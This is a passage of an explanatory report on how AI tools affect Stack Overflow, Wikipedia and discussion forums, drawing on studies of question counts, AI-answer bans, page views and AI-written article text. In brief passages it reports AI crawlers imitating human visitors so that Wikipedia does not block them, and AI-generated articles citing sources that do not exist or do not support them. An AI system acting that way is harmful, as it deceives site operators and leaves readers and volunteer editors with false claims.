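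Deletions don't explain every difference between the published counts, because they can only lower a count, and KIberblick's figure for June 2026 (1,705 questions) is higher than the one PPC Land reported earlier (1,076). PPC Land's series shows a 34% rise from June to July, while KIberblick's shows a 31% fall, and neither is good evidence about whether the decline has stopped. The two series differ by a few hundred questions a month, which is small compared with the site's drop of more than 200,000 a month.

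### The years before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The site received 109,120 questions that month, a little over half its monthly peak. Dror Poleg, who publishes the same monthly counts in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against treating late 2022 as the start of the decline.

Many former users blame the moderators for the site's decline. The rules favour new questions with one clear answer, so beginners often had their questions closed as duplicates within minutes. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Obstacles like these could drive people away even without AI.

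The earlier decline was still much too slow to explain the later numbers. Between 2020 and 2022, the yearly number of questions fell by 28%, or about 15% a year. Lockdowns had inflated the 2020 total, so 15% is a high rate to project forward. Even at that rate, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025. It received 108,981, about 13% of that.

Hostile moderation doesn't explain the change of pace either, because it existed before December 2022, though it may well have made the change larger. Someone who puts up with curt replies because there is nowhere else to ask will leave when a polite alternative appears, and in that case both the moderators and the chatbot caused the departure. The gap between 817,000 and 108,981 also reflects more than the direct effect of AI. The site's moderators went on strike in 2023, and some people presumably left because others had.

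### Comparing Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT was less useful

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow with a difference-in-differences comparison against four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to have affected less. Two were programming sites for people in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT: the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site. The other two were Mathematics Stack Exchange, where people ask university-level questions, and MathOverflow, which is for researchers. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

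The researchers counted weekly posts (questions and answers) for 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after it. Their model accounts for each site's usual number of posts and for weekly changes common to all the sites, such as a drop during a holiday. They attributed any further decline on Stack Overflow after the release to ChatGPT. They used the logarithm of the number of posts, so the model compares percentage changes. For example, if posts fell by 5% on the other sites and by 19% on Stack Overflow, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1 − 0.81/0.95, or about 15%.

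ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by an estimated 15% on average over the six months after its release. The effect was small for about eight weeks, then grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, but after the release they fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year.

Further evidence points to ChatGPT specifically. Posts about the most popular programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, fell more than posts about obscure ones. ChatGPT was better at the popular languages because it had learned from far more examples of them, whereas rude moderation would not obviously affect Python more than other languages. In a 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users were also slightly less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar people who didn't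 use it. The gap was only 0.8 percentage points, but the survey recruited largely through Stack Overflow and so missed many people who had already stopped visiting the site.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Russian and Chinese programmers could reach ChatGPT through software that disguises their location, which would reduce activity on the comparison sites too and make the effect look smaller. Any unrelated problem that affected only Stack Overflow in those months would be counted as an effect of ChatGPT. The researchers added separate trends for each site, extended the data back to 2019 and dropped the Russian and Chinese sites, and the result held each time. They found that questions alone fell by about 10%, with more statistical uncertainty, so answers had fallen by more than questions.

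The comparison ends in spring 2023 because by then good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so no unaffected sites remained to compare with. The best causal estimate therefore covers only the first six months of a four-year decline.

### Programmers on Reddit

Burtch et al. (2023), in *Generative AI and UGC* (user-generated content), compared Stack Overflow from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. They later reported that posting fell roughly 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release, which is close to the other estimate. They found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums.

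They attribute the difference to what they call social fabric. Stack Overflow discourages small talk, and moderators remove greetings and opinions. On Reddit, programmers ask technical questions but also complain about their managers, argue about tools and congratulate one another on first jobs. A chatbot can answer the technical questions, but it doesn't provide the company of other programmers. If this is right, other systems that depend on human participants would also be safer from substitution the more their users value one another's company as well as the content.

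A year-on-year comparison is a weak test of that idea. If a Reddit community had been growing by 15% a year and ChatGPT took away 15%, its numbers would look flat. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two groups of forums over the same months. One was 26 forums where people ask for facts or procedures, such as legal advice, personal finance and technical support. The other was 90 hobby forums on subjects like knitting and houseplants, where members mostly post photographs and projects. Posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

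Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts might have replaced posts by people who left. They ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts and looked only at the difference between the two groups of forums, so that a constant rate of false positives would cancel out. The share of AI text rose two to three percentage points more in the advice forums. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% fall in human posts, the smallest fall that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

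Their most useful contribution to the dispute was to repeat the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, as if something had launched on each one. They kept finding "effects", some as large as the published ones, because activity on different kinds of forum had been diverging for years. For example, forums for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask others to identify odd objects, appeared to lose 18% of their posts to ChatGPT, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

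Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this kind could account for any of the published estimates, including those for Stack Overflow. This is a fair warning about the early, modest figures, and one reason not to treat 15% or 25% as precise. But drift can't explain the whole decline, since no forum's ordinary drift resembles a fall from 109,120 questions a month to 969. The Reddit result is also limited, because it rests mainly on the first half-year after ChatGPT's release and covers lawyers' and doctors' forums more than programmers'. Still, people kept asking strangers on Reddit for facts during the same months they were leaving Stack Overflow.

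### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to check whether ChatGPT had displaced only low-quality questions. They classed each post as good, neutral or bad by comparing its upvotes and downvotes five weeks after publication. The share of bad questions stayed flat after ChatGPT's release, and the proportions for answers didn't change either, so they concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as bad ones.

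Researchers who measured difficulty instead of votes found a large change. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, analysed two years of posts and estimated that ChatGPT had lengthened questions, answers and code examples and made questions harder across programming languages. Quentin Gallea also found that later questions were more complex and better documented, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

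*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the longest data series. It sampled 30 questions a day over five years, 54,600 in all, mostly to study Python, and used an AI model to grade each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. Before ChatGPT, 33% of the questions were basic. Three years after its release, about 7% were, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, measured by the number of possible paths through a program. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects with a large archive of past posts, which gave models the most to learn from.

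The findings on votes and difficulty can both be right. Votes reflect whether readers found a question clear and useful, and a good question from a beginner can earn as many votes as a good question from an expert. The vote data also end after six months, when the mix of questions had only begun to shift.

Advanced questions have become a larger share of the total, but their number has probably fallen. Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 4,166 in December 2025, according to KIberblick. If Han and colleagues' shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen 86%, from about 16,400 a month to about 2,200, and basic questions 99%, from roughly 36,000 to 280.

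Stack Overflow's management describes the change more favourably. In a reply to the obituaries, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president for community cites the company's latest developer survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Respondents also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check what an AI tool had told them. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took part. Respondents may well ask a higher proportion of advanced questions than they used to, but the site as a whole can't be receiving more of them, because it received only 969 questions of any kind in September 2026.

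On one sister site of Stack Overflow, service got worse as the number of questions fell, even though fewer people were competing for the volunteers' attention. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a Stack Exchange forum for people who write software for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. It reports that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three and a half hours to nearly thirteen. A smaller share of later questions ended with an accepted answer, although they more often included the error message and the code, which should make a question easier to answer.

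AI can't be the whole reason for the Ethereum forum's decline. The share of answered questions in which the asker accepted an answer fell by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by 5 points afterwards. The forum had also lost most of its experts before ChatGPT arrived. People with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 54% of the accepted answers in 2020 and 11% in 2022. Cryptocurrency also booms and slumps for reasons unrelated to AI, and the number of people writing software for it presumably does too.

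### Which people left

Researchers disagree about whether posting fell more among beginners or experts. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the community. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time posters, a little over a fifth among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among people with more than 100.

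The estimates probably differ partly because they use different comparisons. If the number of newcomers was falling on every question-and-answer site in early 2023, comparing Stack Overflow with the previous year would attribute its whole loss to ChatGPT, while comparing it with other sites would exclude most of that loss.

*When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, tracks 24,304 contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established contributors tended to leave first, but their departure rate didn't rise, while the rate for contributors with high reputations rose and steadily closed the gap.

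This conflicts with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found the smallest decline among newcomers, and a smaller decline among experts than among people with moderate experience. The newcomer results are easier to reconcile. If a thousand people post for the first time every week, before and after ChatGPT, but twice as many of them never return afterward, posts by first-time authors stay constant, while a count of departures would show the least established people leaving fastest. The difference over experts may be due to timing, since Ching describes departures that accelerated, and the posting data stop in May 2023.

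Researchers also disagree about why experts contribute less. Ching argues that experts leave because a chatbot's answers look as polished as theirs, so effort no longer distinguishes them. Ching calls this signal compression, and it resembles adverse selection in the used-car market. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest, more simply, that experts write fewer answers because a good answer gets less attention when fewer people use the site.

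Kim and colleagues' data help to choose between these explanations. They classed people with at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT as consumers if at least 80% of those posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80% were answers. After ChatGPT's release, producers wrote fewer answers, but the share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points. For consumers, the share fell by two points and then kept falling. Askers could evidently still recognize experienced answerers' work, or at least trusted their names, which counts against signal compression. However, producers may still have felt undervalued, and acceptance reflects only the asker's judgement.

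Kim and colleagues also report that consumers shifted from asking to answering, perhaps because AI gave them the confidence to try. Their answers came to resemble those that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to the same questions, while the producers' answers did not. But the number of consumers who answered fell by more than half, and the average number of answers per consumer rose mainly because occasional answerers stopped. Of the 7,308 consumers who had answered something in the year before the release, 4,506 answered nothing in the year after, and only 611 others started answering.

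Producers were the only group that asked as many questions as before. Their questions were also more likely than other people's to be about subjects new to the site. About 3.3% of producers' questions carried a label that had not existed before ChatGPT, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. Kim and colleagues used no comparison site, so other events of 2023 may account for some of these changes.

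### Private chats and the missing archive

Programmers still run into problems and solve them. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that the fall in questions on Stack Overflow is as consistent with a move to private chats and company wikis as with a loss of knowledge. Post counts from one site can't distinguish between the two.

Asking a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow is usually better for the person with the problem. The chatbot replies within seconds, works on the person's own code and never closes a question as a duplicate. Today's coding agents can also run the program and test their own fixes, which Stack Overflow volunteers could not do with a stranger's program. Any loss falls on everyone else, and its size depends on whether the solution is posted where they can find it.

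When a programmer solves a problem in a private AI chat, other people can't see the solution. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their AI tools the same question and get five slightly different answers, whereas previously somebody would have written down the solution and linked to the Stack Overflow page. Knowledge in a company wiki reaches colleagues but not the public. AI firms may learn from conversations with their users and can then pass one programmer's solution on to millions of others, but only through their own products. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this would entrench the leading firm, because its model would keep learning from its users while competitors had less and less of the public data they rely on.

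Even if the knowledge has moved to AI chats rather than vanished, less of it is now shared publicly. Anyone could read, copy and correct a Stack Overflow answer, and the site's licences let others reuse it, but none of this is true of a chat log.

Models can do without forum posts about a new programming library if they can work out how it behaves from its documentation and source code. KIberblick considers it an open question whether they can. If they can't, there will be fewer worked problems to draw on for every library released after the forum's decline. The effect of such a shortage on the models is part of the wider problem of training data.

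Stack Overflow says its knowledge survives because AI tools learn from the archive and repeat it inside the programs where developers write code. That accurately describes what happens to old answers but doesn't explain where new ones will come from. One possible source is Stack Overflow for Agents, a trial service the company opened in 2026, where AI agents post solutions and verify one another's. If it works, some of what agents find out in private would become public. But human readers would have to trust answers that few humans had checked, and the company has not yet shown that owners will let their agents share.

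### Banning AI answers

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The problem at first was congestion, because users could paste a question into ChatGPT and post the reply in seconds, while a volunteer needed several minutes to find that a fluent answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information.

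Enforcing the ban led to a conflict between the volunteer moderators and Stack Exchange, Inc., the company that runs the site. In 2023 the company, concerned about false accusations, restricted how moderators could act against posts they suspected of being AI-written. The moderators objected both to the restriction and to how the company had decided on it. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* describes how they suspended their work, signed petitions and in some cases left for Codidact, a community-run rival. The strike ended on 2 August 2023. The Collective traces the anger to years of decisions the company made without consulting contributors, the last of which was the AI policy.

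Some AI text got past the rules, though nobody knows how much. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) finds that words language models overuse became more common on the network's code-heavy sites. Part of the rise came from regular contributors who had been answering since before ChatGPT. They may have used AI to draft or polish their answers, or picked up its vocabulary. Of 3.55 million answers in a September 2023 copy of the sites, only 4,663 had disappeared by April 2024, and 1,867 of those dated from after ChatGPT's release. On code-heavy sites, the deleted answers had nearly twice as many of the overused words as those that stayed, so moderators seem to have chosen roughly the right ones. They had presumably removed other answers before the first copy was made.

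By April 2023, 18 sites in the network had banned AI answers, on different dates, and about 160 had not. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) used this as a natural experiment in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They matched 15 of the sites with bans to 85 similar sites without them, on features such as age, traffic and how many questions got an answer, and followed both groups from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023. An AI detector labelled 3.6% of the 230,000 answers in the sample as machine-written. After the bans, that share fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others.

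Questions increased by about 13% on the sites with bans, while the number of answers per question stayed the same. The proportion of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours, the usual time for one to arrive, fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%. A site that used to receive 100 questions, 17 of them with an accepted answer within eight hours, would now receive about 113, with about 15 accepted answers in that time.

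Both effects came entirely from sites about subjects such as language, culture and the arts, where questions rose by about a quarter and quick acceptance fell by nearly seven points. Ma and colleagues found no significant change in either on science and technology sites. They suggest that people who ask about matters of taste or experience care more that a person replies, so a ban makes the site more attractive to them. The bans also removed the help of chatbots, which could quickly produce acceptable replies on those subjects. After the bans, people wrote longer and more personal questions and answers, which takes time.

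It is less clear whether slower acceptance means worse answers. If an asker accepts a plausible machine-written answer in ten minutes, these figures count it as a success even if it is wrong, and errors are hardest to notice in subjects where answers can't be tested. The bans might have looked less harmful if the researchers had been able to judge the answers' accuracy.

None of this describes Stack Overflow itself. The busiest site in the matched sample received about 525 questions a week, when Stack Overflow was receiving around 25,000. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng, which Ma and colleagues cite as a contrary result. In a sample that came mostly from Stack Overflow, Wang and Zheng found that both questions and answers declined after the ban. Their explanation is that AI had made answering easier, so the ban reduced answers, and people then asked less because they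 expected fewer replies.

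## Wikipedia: fewer human readers, and whether editors follow

Wikipedia is a free encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. It has more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). It carries no advertising and relies on donations. Most readers come for a fact and, like the programmers who left Stack Overflow, would presumably accept it from a machine. But editors supply those facts, and nearly all of them started as readers.

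Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, describes how readers and editors depend on each other. Henner once chaired the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site. In this account, a reader notices a mistake, clicks "edit" and goes on to become a contributor. Readers also see the banners that ask for donations. Editors keep going partly because they know people read their work, and that work keeps the articles good enough to attract more readers.

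If AI tools answer people's questions, fewer people visit Wikipedia, so fewer start editing or donate, and the articles slowly go out of date. The Wikimedia Foundation gave this warning in October 2025, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

The worry predates chatbots, and in 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then the Foundation's head of research, called it the "paradox of reuse". When other services reuse Wikipedia's content more widely, fewer people visit the site where volunteers produce it, which may eventually leave less to reuse. At the time, the main reusers were search engines that displayed facts beside their results. AI would do real damage in this way only if it took readers away, the loss of readers reduced editing, and the reduced editing made articles worse. The evidence is much better for the first step than for the other two.

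### Bots that looked like readers

In May 2025 Wikipedia's readership seemed to be growing. Page views by apparent humans were up 9% on the year before, and views from Brazil were up 440%, from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Wikimedia Foundation staff recorded their doubts about the growth in *Investigate rise in May 2025 unique devices and reader metrics* (2025), a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public system for tracking technical problems.

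The Brazilian visitors were bots imitating people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that programs collecting text for AI companies do this so that websites don't block them. After the Foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic, it found that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

The 8% fall is approximate. The revised counts begin in April 2025, so the 2024 figures may still include bots that the old system missed, which would make the fall look too large. Bots that still escape detection would make it look too small. The Foundation's Movement Insights analysts estimate that its projects together averaged 19.4 billion monthly views in the year to June 2024 and 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025, a fall of 7%. Their series had been rising since 2016, whereas Henner calculates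 that yearly views fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025. The two series probably exclude different amounts of automated traffic. Known bots alone made more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues, about half as many as Henner attributes to people.

Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles from a list of important topics that editors maintain, and compared their views in eight languages in the year to March 2026 with those in 2016–2019. Views fell by 26% overall. Articles on mathematics, physical science and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, depending on the language. Biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. The ranking of subjects was almost the same in every language.

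AI could explain this pattern, since chatbots can explain a theorem well, while people often look up a person because of something in the news. But Villa's baseline ends three years before ChatGPT's release, so the figures also reflect other changes. English lost the least, at 15%, even though the best models work best in English. Villa thinks AI is probably the largest cause, but also points to social media, phone apps and changes to Google search.

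### What Google's AI answers cost Wikipedia

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above the links in ordinary American search results. Someone who wants to know the height of a mountain can read it there without opening the Wikipedia article it may have come from. Google argues that the feature helps websites because the answers link to their sources, and Wikipedia is among the sources they cite most often.

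Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design. They counted the monthly visits from search engines to each language version of 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and of 530,873 that exist in both English and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe, where Google did not introduce AI search summaries by default until 2025.

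Before AI Overviews launched, the average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 search visits a month. Afterwards it received 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, which AI Overviews can't explain because German readers mostly didn't have them. If the English articles had also lost 10.8%, they would have received about 3,764 visits. The actual figure is 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. The French comparison gives an estimate of 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

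If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google extended the feature to other countries during the year. But readers who arrive from Google often click through to other articles, and the estimate leaves out those lost views.

Search visits to the English and German editions moved closely together in the five months before the launch, and a test with a fictitious launch in March 2024 found no effect. The researchers could still be confident of a loss if unrelated drift between the editions reached 40% of the largest monthly change seen before the launch, or 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. Germany hosted the European football championship that summer and Paris the Olympics, which may have lifted searches in German and French, although the American election would have lifted searches in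 English.

A comparison with Japanese articles gives a much larger loss, 16.5%. It covers only the months before Google brought the feature to Japan in August 2024, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat it as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size. A loss of around 5% in the first eight months is the better estimate, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size now that the feature is far more widespread. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) describes the fall in page views and in visits from Google as structural rather than temporary.

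### Have editors followed?

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for an effect of ChatGPT on the readership and editing of the same articles. They had GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, write an encyclopedia entry from the title of each of 2,206 popular, recently created English articles, then scored how closely each entry resembled the real article. ChatGPT could presumably replace the articles it imitated best more easily than the others, so the researchers split the articles in half by score and compared how readership and editing changed in each half between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

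Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. For articles older than ten months, the effect on views remained, but the effect on edits was close to zero.

Even the result for views may not show that readers switched to chatbots. The gap opened because views of the articles that ChatGPT imitated badly rose, while views of those it imitated well hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the badly imitated articles probably included many about recent events, and a busy year for news could have widened the gap.

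The number of editors has changed much less since ChatGPT than it did before. ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'* reports that the number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 54,510 in March 2007 and fell to about 40,000 by around 2009. A nearly identical count was about 37,750 in December 2025. English Wikipedia therefore lost more than a quarter of its regular editors in about two years, when AI played no part, and about 6% in the next sixteen. By a looser measure, more than 600,000 accounts across all languages made at least one edit in the past 30 days, 45% of them on the English edition.

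Recruitment looks worse. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. By Henner's count, page views fell only 9% over the same period, so a smaller share of readers is signing up, and most of the drop in registrations must have some cause other than lost readership. One possible cause is the shift to phones, which are awkward for editing and rose from 62% to 74% of traffic. If registrations fell in proportion to readers, the 8% loss of readers in 2025 would reduce them by fewer than 20,000 a month, compared with the total drop of 115,000 since 2016. Henner describes AI as accelerating a decline that was already under way.

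Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia's page views and new registrations move together. In April 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown, page views rose 25% and registrations rose 28%. People at home also had more time to edit, so the extra readers may not have caused the extra registrations.

The busiest 1% of editors on English Wikipedia have taken on a growing share of nearly every kind of work, according to Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), who analysed almost 25 years of editing, including the pages where editors discuss articles and settle policy. The share of active editors who took part in policy discussions each month fell from a peak of about 7% to 0.8% by June 2025.

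Reeves and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT changed these trends. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to policy pages dropped by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to the discussions about those pages dropped by 25%, but the longer trends stayed the same. Because the study measures these drops relative to article editing, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing itself. If AI had cut every kind of editing by a tenth, the comparison would have shown no change.

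Villa offers some evidence for the last step in the loop, from well-kept articles back to readers. Among the English articles in the sample, the tenth that people had edited most recently lost 7% of their views, while the tenth that people had gone longest without editing lost 34%. Editors also tend to update widely read articles, so part of the gap may reflect the effect of readership on editing. In Japanese the gap was one percentage point, and across all the languages together, topic mattered more than upkeep.

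### AI text in the articles

AI-generated text also enters Wikipedia through edits. To estimate how much, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff in 2024 ran newly created articles through two AI-text detectors, set so that they wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles, or about 25 a day, since English Wikipedia gains roughly 500 articles a day. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject.

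Wiki Education, an American nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, ran an AI-text detector over 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178, and staff checked their references. About 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, and more than two thirds cited real sources that did not contain the information attributed to them.

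The second fault takes volunteers far longer to find. An editor can expose an invented book title with one search, but has to read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the sentence, and the source may be behind a paywall or in a distant library. If an article has 20 references and each takes six minutes to check, a volunteer needs two hours to verify text that took a few minutes to generate. Fluent generated text also lacks the clumsy wording and bad formatting that once helped editors decide what to check first. The result is congestion, with the added problem that a Wikipedia article goes online before anyone has checked it.

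English Wikipedia first let administrators delete, without the usual week of discussion, pages that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. A group of volunteers organises the clean-up. In March 2026, after long and sometimes heated debates, editors prohibited AI-generated article text, except for light copy-editing of an editor's own writing and translation from other editions, both subject to human review. Other editions set their own rules, and German Wikipedia has considered an outright ban.

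Editors have also resisted the Foundation's own use of AI. In June 2025 it paused a trial of AI-written article summaries within days, after strong opposition from editors. They do accept some automation, and approved bots made nearly 40% of all edits in 2024, mostly routine jobs such as fixing links and reverting vandalism.

### WikiVault, a translation tool in Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia chose to work with AI and later had to limit its use. It has roughly a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, by one editor's estimate, so its editors have long filled gaps by translating. Ordinary translation software breaks the code that Wikipedia uses for links, citations and information boxes. With money from Wikimedia Korea, a local association, an experienced editor built WikiVault, which uses a language model to translate a whole English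 article and also converts the code. The editor sees the original and the translation side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes.

In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tracked use of the tool from its launch on 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026. Its developers had required people to switch it on in their settings because they feared a flood of articles that others would have to clean up. Only 55 editors used it, and nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it. The 55 editors created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new articles, an average of 138 each. The text they added with the tool made up 27% of all text added to the encyclopedia.

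The researchers paired 4,360 WikiVault articles with articles that people had created without the tool in the same week and on the same broad topic. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at the start. In their first week they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, possibly in many cases by their own authors tidying up. After that, the difference in removals nearly vanished. Twelve weeks later the WikiVault articles were still 65% longer, so the cuts had removed very little.

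In the week after creation, WikiVault articles were also about two percentage points less likely than the others to receive any human edit. This could mean that they needed less correction, or that nobody was checking them. They got about 30% more views than the comparison articles in the first two weeks, but only about half as many in weeks 11 and 12.

In the week after someone used WikiVault to expand an existing article, that article was 8.2 percentage points more likely than similar articles to be edited again and 5.4 points more likely to have text cut. Both differences faded within a month. Relative to similar articles, the expanded articles were about nine times as long in the week of the WikiVault edit and 2.6 times as long four weeks later. So few of them lost text that general pruning can't easily explain this drop, and a few very long articles may account for much of it.

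Reviews of the translations fell behind. One user told the researchers that they usually published a translation immediately and added it to a personal list to review later. Another pointed to 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. If ten volunteers each spent five hours a week on this queue and needed an hour per article, they would review 50 articles a week, while WikiVault was adding almost 180.

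Editors first set up a separate list for WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it. When the queue persisted, one of the tool's supporters, who feared a proposal to ban AI altogether, suggested limiting how many translations each person could make per day. The community debated the idea on its main discussion page and introduced a daily limit on 23 February 2026. The proposal also would have let administrators withdraw the tool from people who abused it. WikiVault edits normally carry a visible label, so the community could measure the problem before deciding what to do, whereas editors of other Wikipedias have to guess which text came from a chatbot.

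Interviewees said that WikiVault brought in English Wikipedia's judgements about what matters along with its facts, a problem that doesn't show up in a queue. One had to correct Central Asian place and personal names that the English edition had taken from Russian spellings, and noticed more colleagues treating the English article as the correct model. Editors responded with events devoted to Korean subjects, and one travelled to two historic towns to photograph material that translation couldn't supply. The number of articles without an English counterpart held steady.

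Song and colleagues interviewed only ten of the tool's users and nobody who had avoided it, and one of the researchers is a member of Wikimedia Korea, which paid for it. The measurements come from public logs and don't depend on the interviews, but they don't show whether the translations were accurate. The researchers also say that WikiVault worked because its users had learned to judge an article through years of writing and translating by hand, and that newcomers who start with the tool may not acquire that skill.

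The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition can be a poor measure of its community. The Cebuano edition, written in a language of the southern Philippines, is the second-largest in the world because bots created most of its 6.1 million articles, but it has few active users to maintain them.

### Why Wikipedia has held up better than Stack Overflow

Wikipedia reportedly lost 8% of its human page views in a year, a small decline compared with Stack Overflow's loss of nearly all its new questions. The main reason is probably that the two sites lose different things when a visitor goes elsewhere. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, Stack Overflow loses a question, and volunteers lose their reason to write an answer. Wikipedia readers who get a date from Google usually weren't going to edit anything, and editors can keep improving articles without waiting for somebody to ask.

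Lyu and colleagues suggest that readers and editors also have different motives. Most readers want a quick fact, which a chatbot supplies well, while editors write partly because they enjoy it and partly in return for other people's contributions. People can still enjoy writing an article on medieval Hungary even if a machine can write one, at least as long as somebody reads theirs.

Wikipedia's volunteers had more control over their response to AI than Stack Overflow's striking moderators did. Wikipedia's editors wrote their own prohibition, and the Wikimedia Foundation backed down over the AI summaries. This control probably kept some experienced editors from leaving, though nobody has measured how many.

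Wikipedia's losses may also take longer to appear. Many regular editors joined years ago, so a shortage of newcomers becomes serious only as those editors stop. Stack Overflow's decline was visible every month in a public count of questions, but Wikipedia's article count would keep rising even if the site lost a few thousand of its most experienced editors. The first sign of trouble might be a growing list of pages that nobody had checked, as in Korea.

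## Digg and Reddit: AI accounts in discussion forums

People visit discussion forums largely to hear from other people, whereas Wikipedia readers seldom notice who wrote a sentence. A reply about living with diabetes helps because the writer has diabetes, and a high vote count is informative because many people liked the post.

Digg and Reddit rely on their users to submit links and comments and to vote on them, and the votes determine what everyone sees. Digg opened in 2004 and once drew about 40 million visitors a month. An unpopular redesign in 2010 drove many of its users to Reddit, which had opened in 2005, and Digg's owners sold it off in 2012. In March 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder, Alexis Ohanian, bought it back with several venture capital firms.

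### Two months of the new Digg

Rose and Ohanian expected bots on Digg. According to Slashdot's *Digg Launches Its New Reddit Rival To the Public* (2026), Rose did not want to put users through the kind of identity check that banks use. Digg would instead combine small signals of trust. For example, members of a forum for owners of a smart ring might have to prove they owned one, and phones might confirm that several members had attended the same meetup.

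Digg was invitation-only at first. FutureParty's *The Revamped Digg Launches Publicly* reports that it had 67,000 users in 21 communities at that stage. On 14 January 2026, Digg opened to everyone and let anyone start a community.

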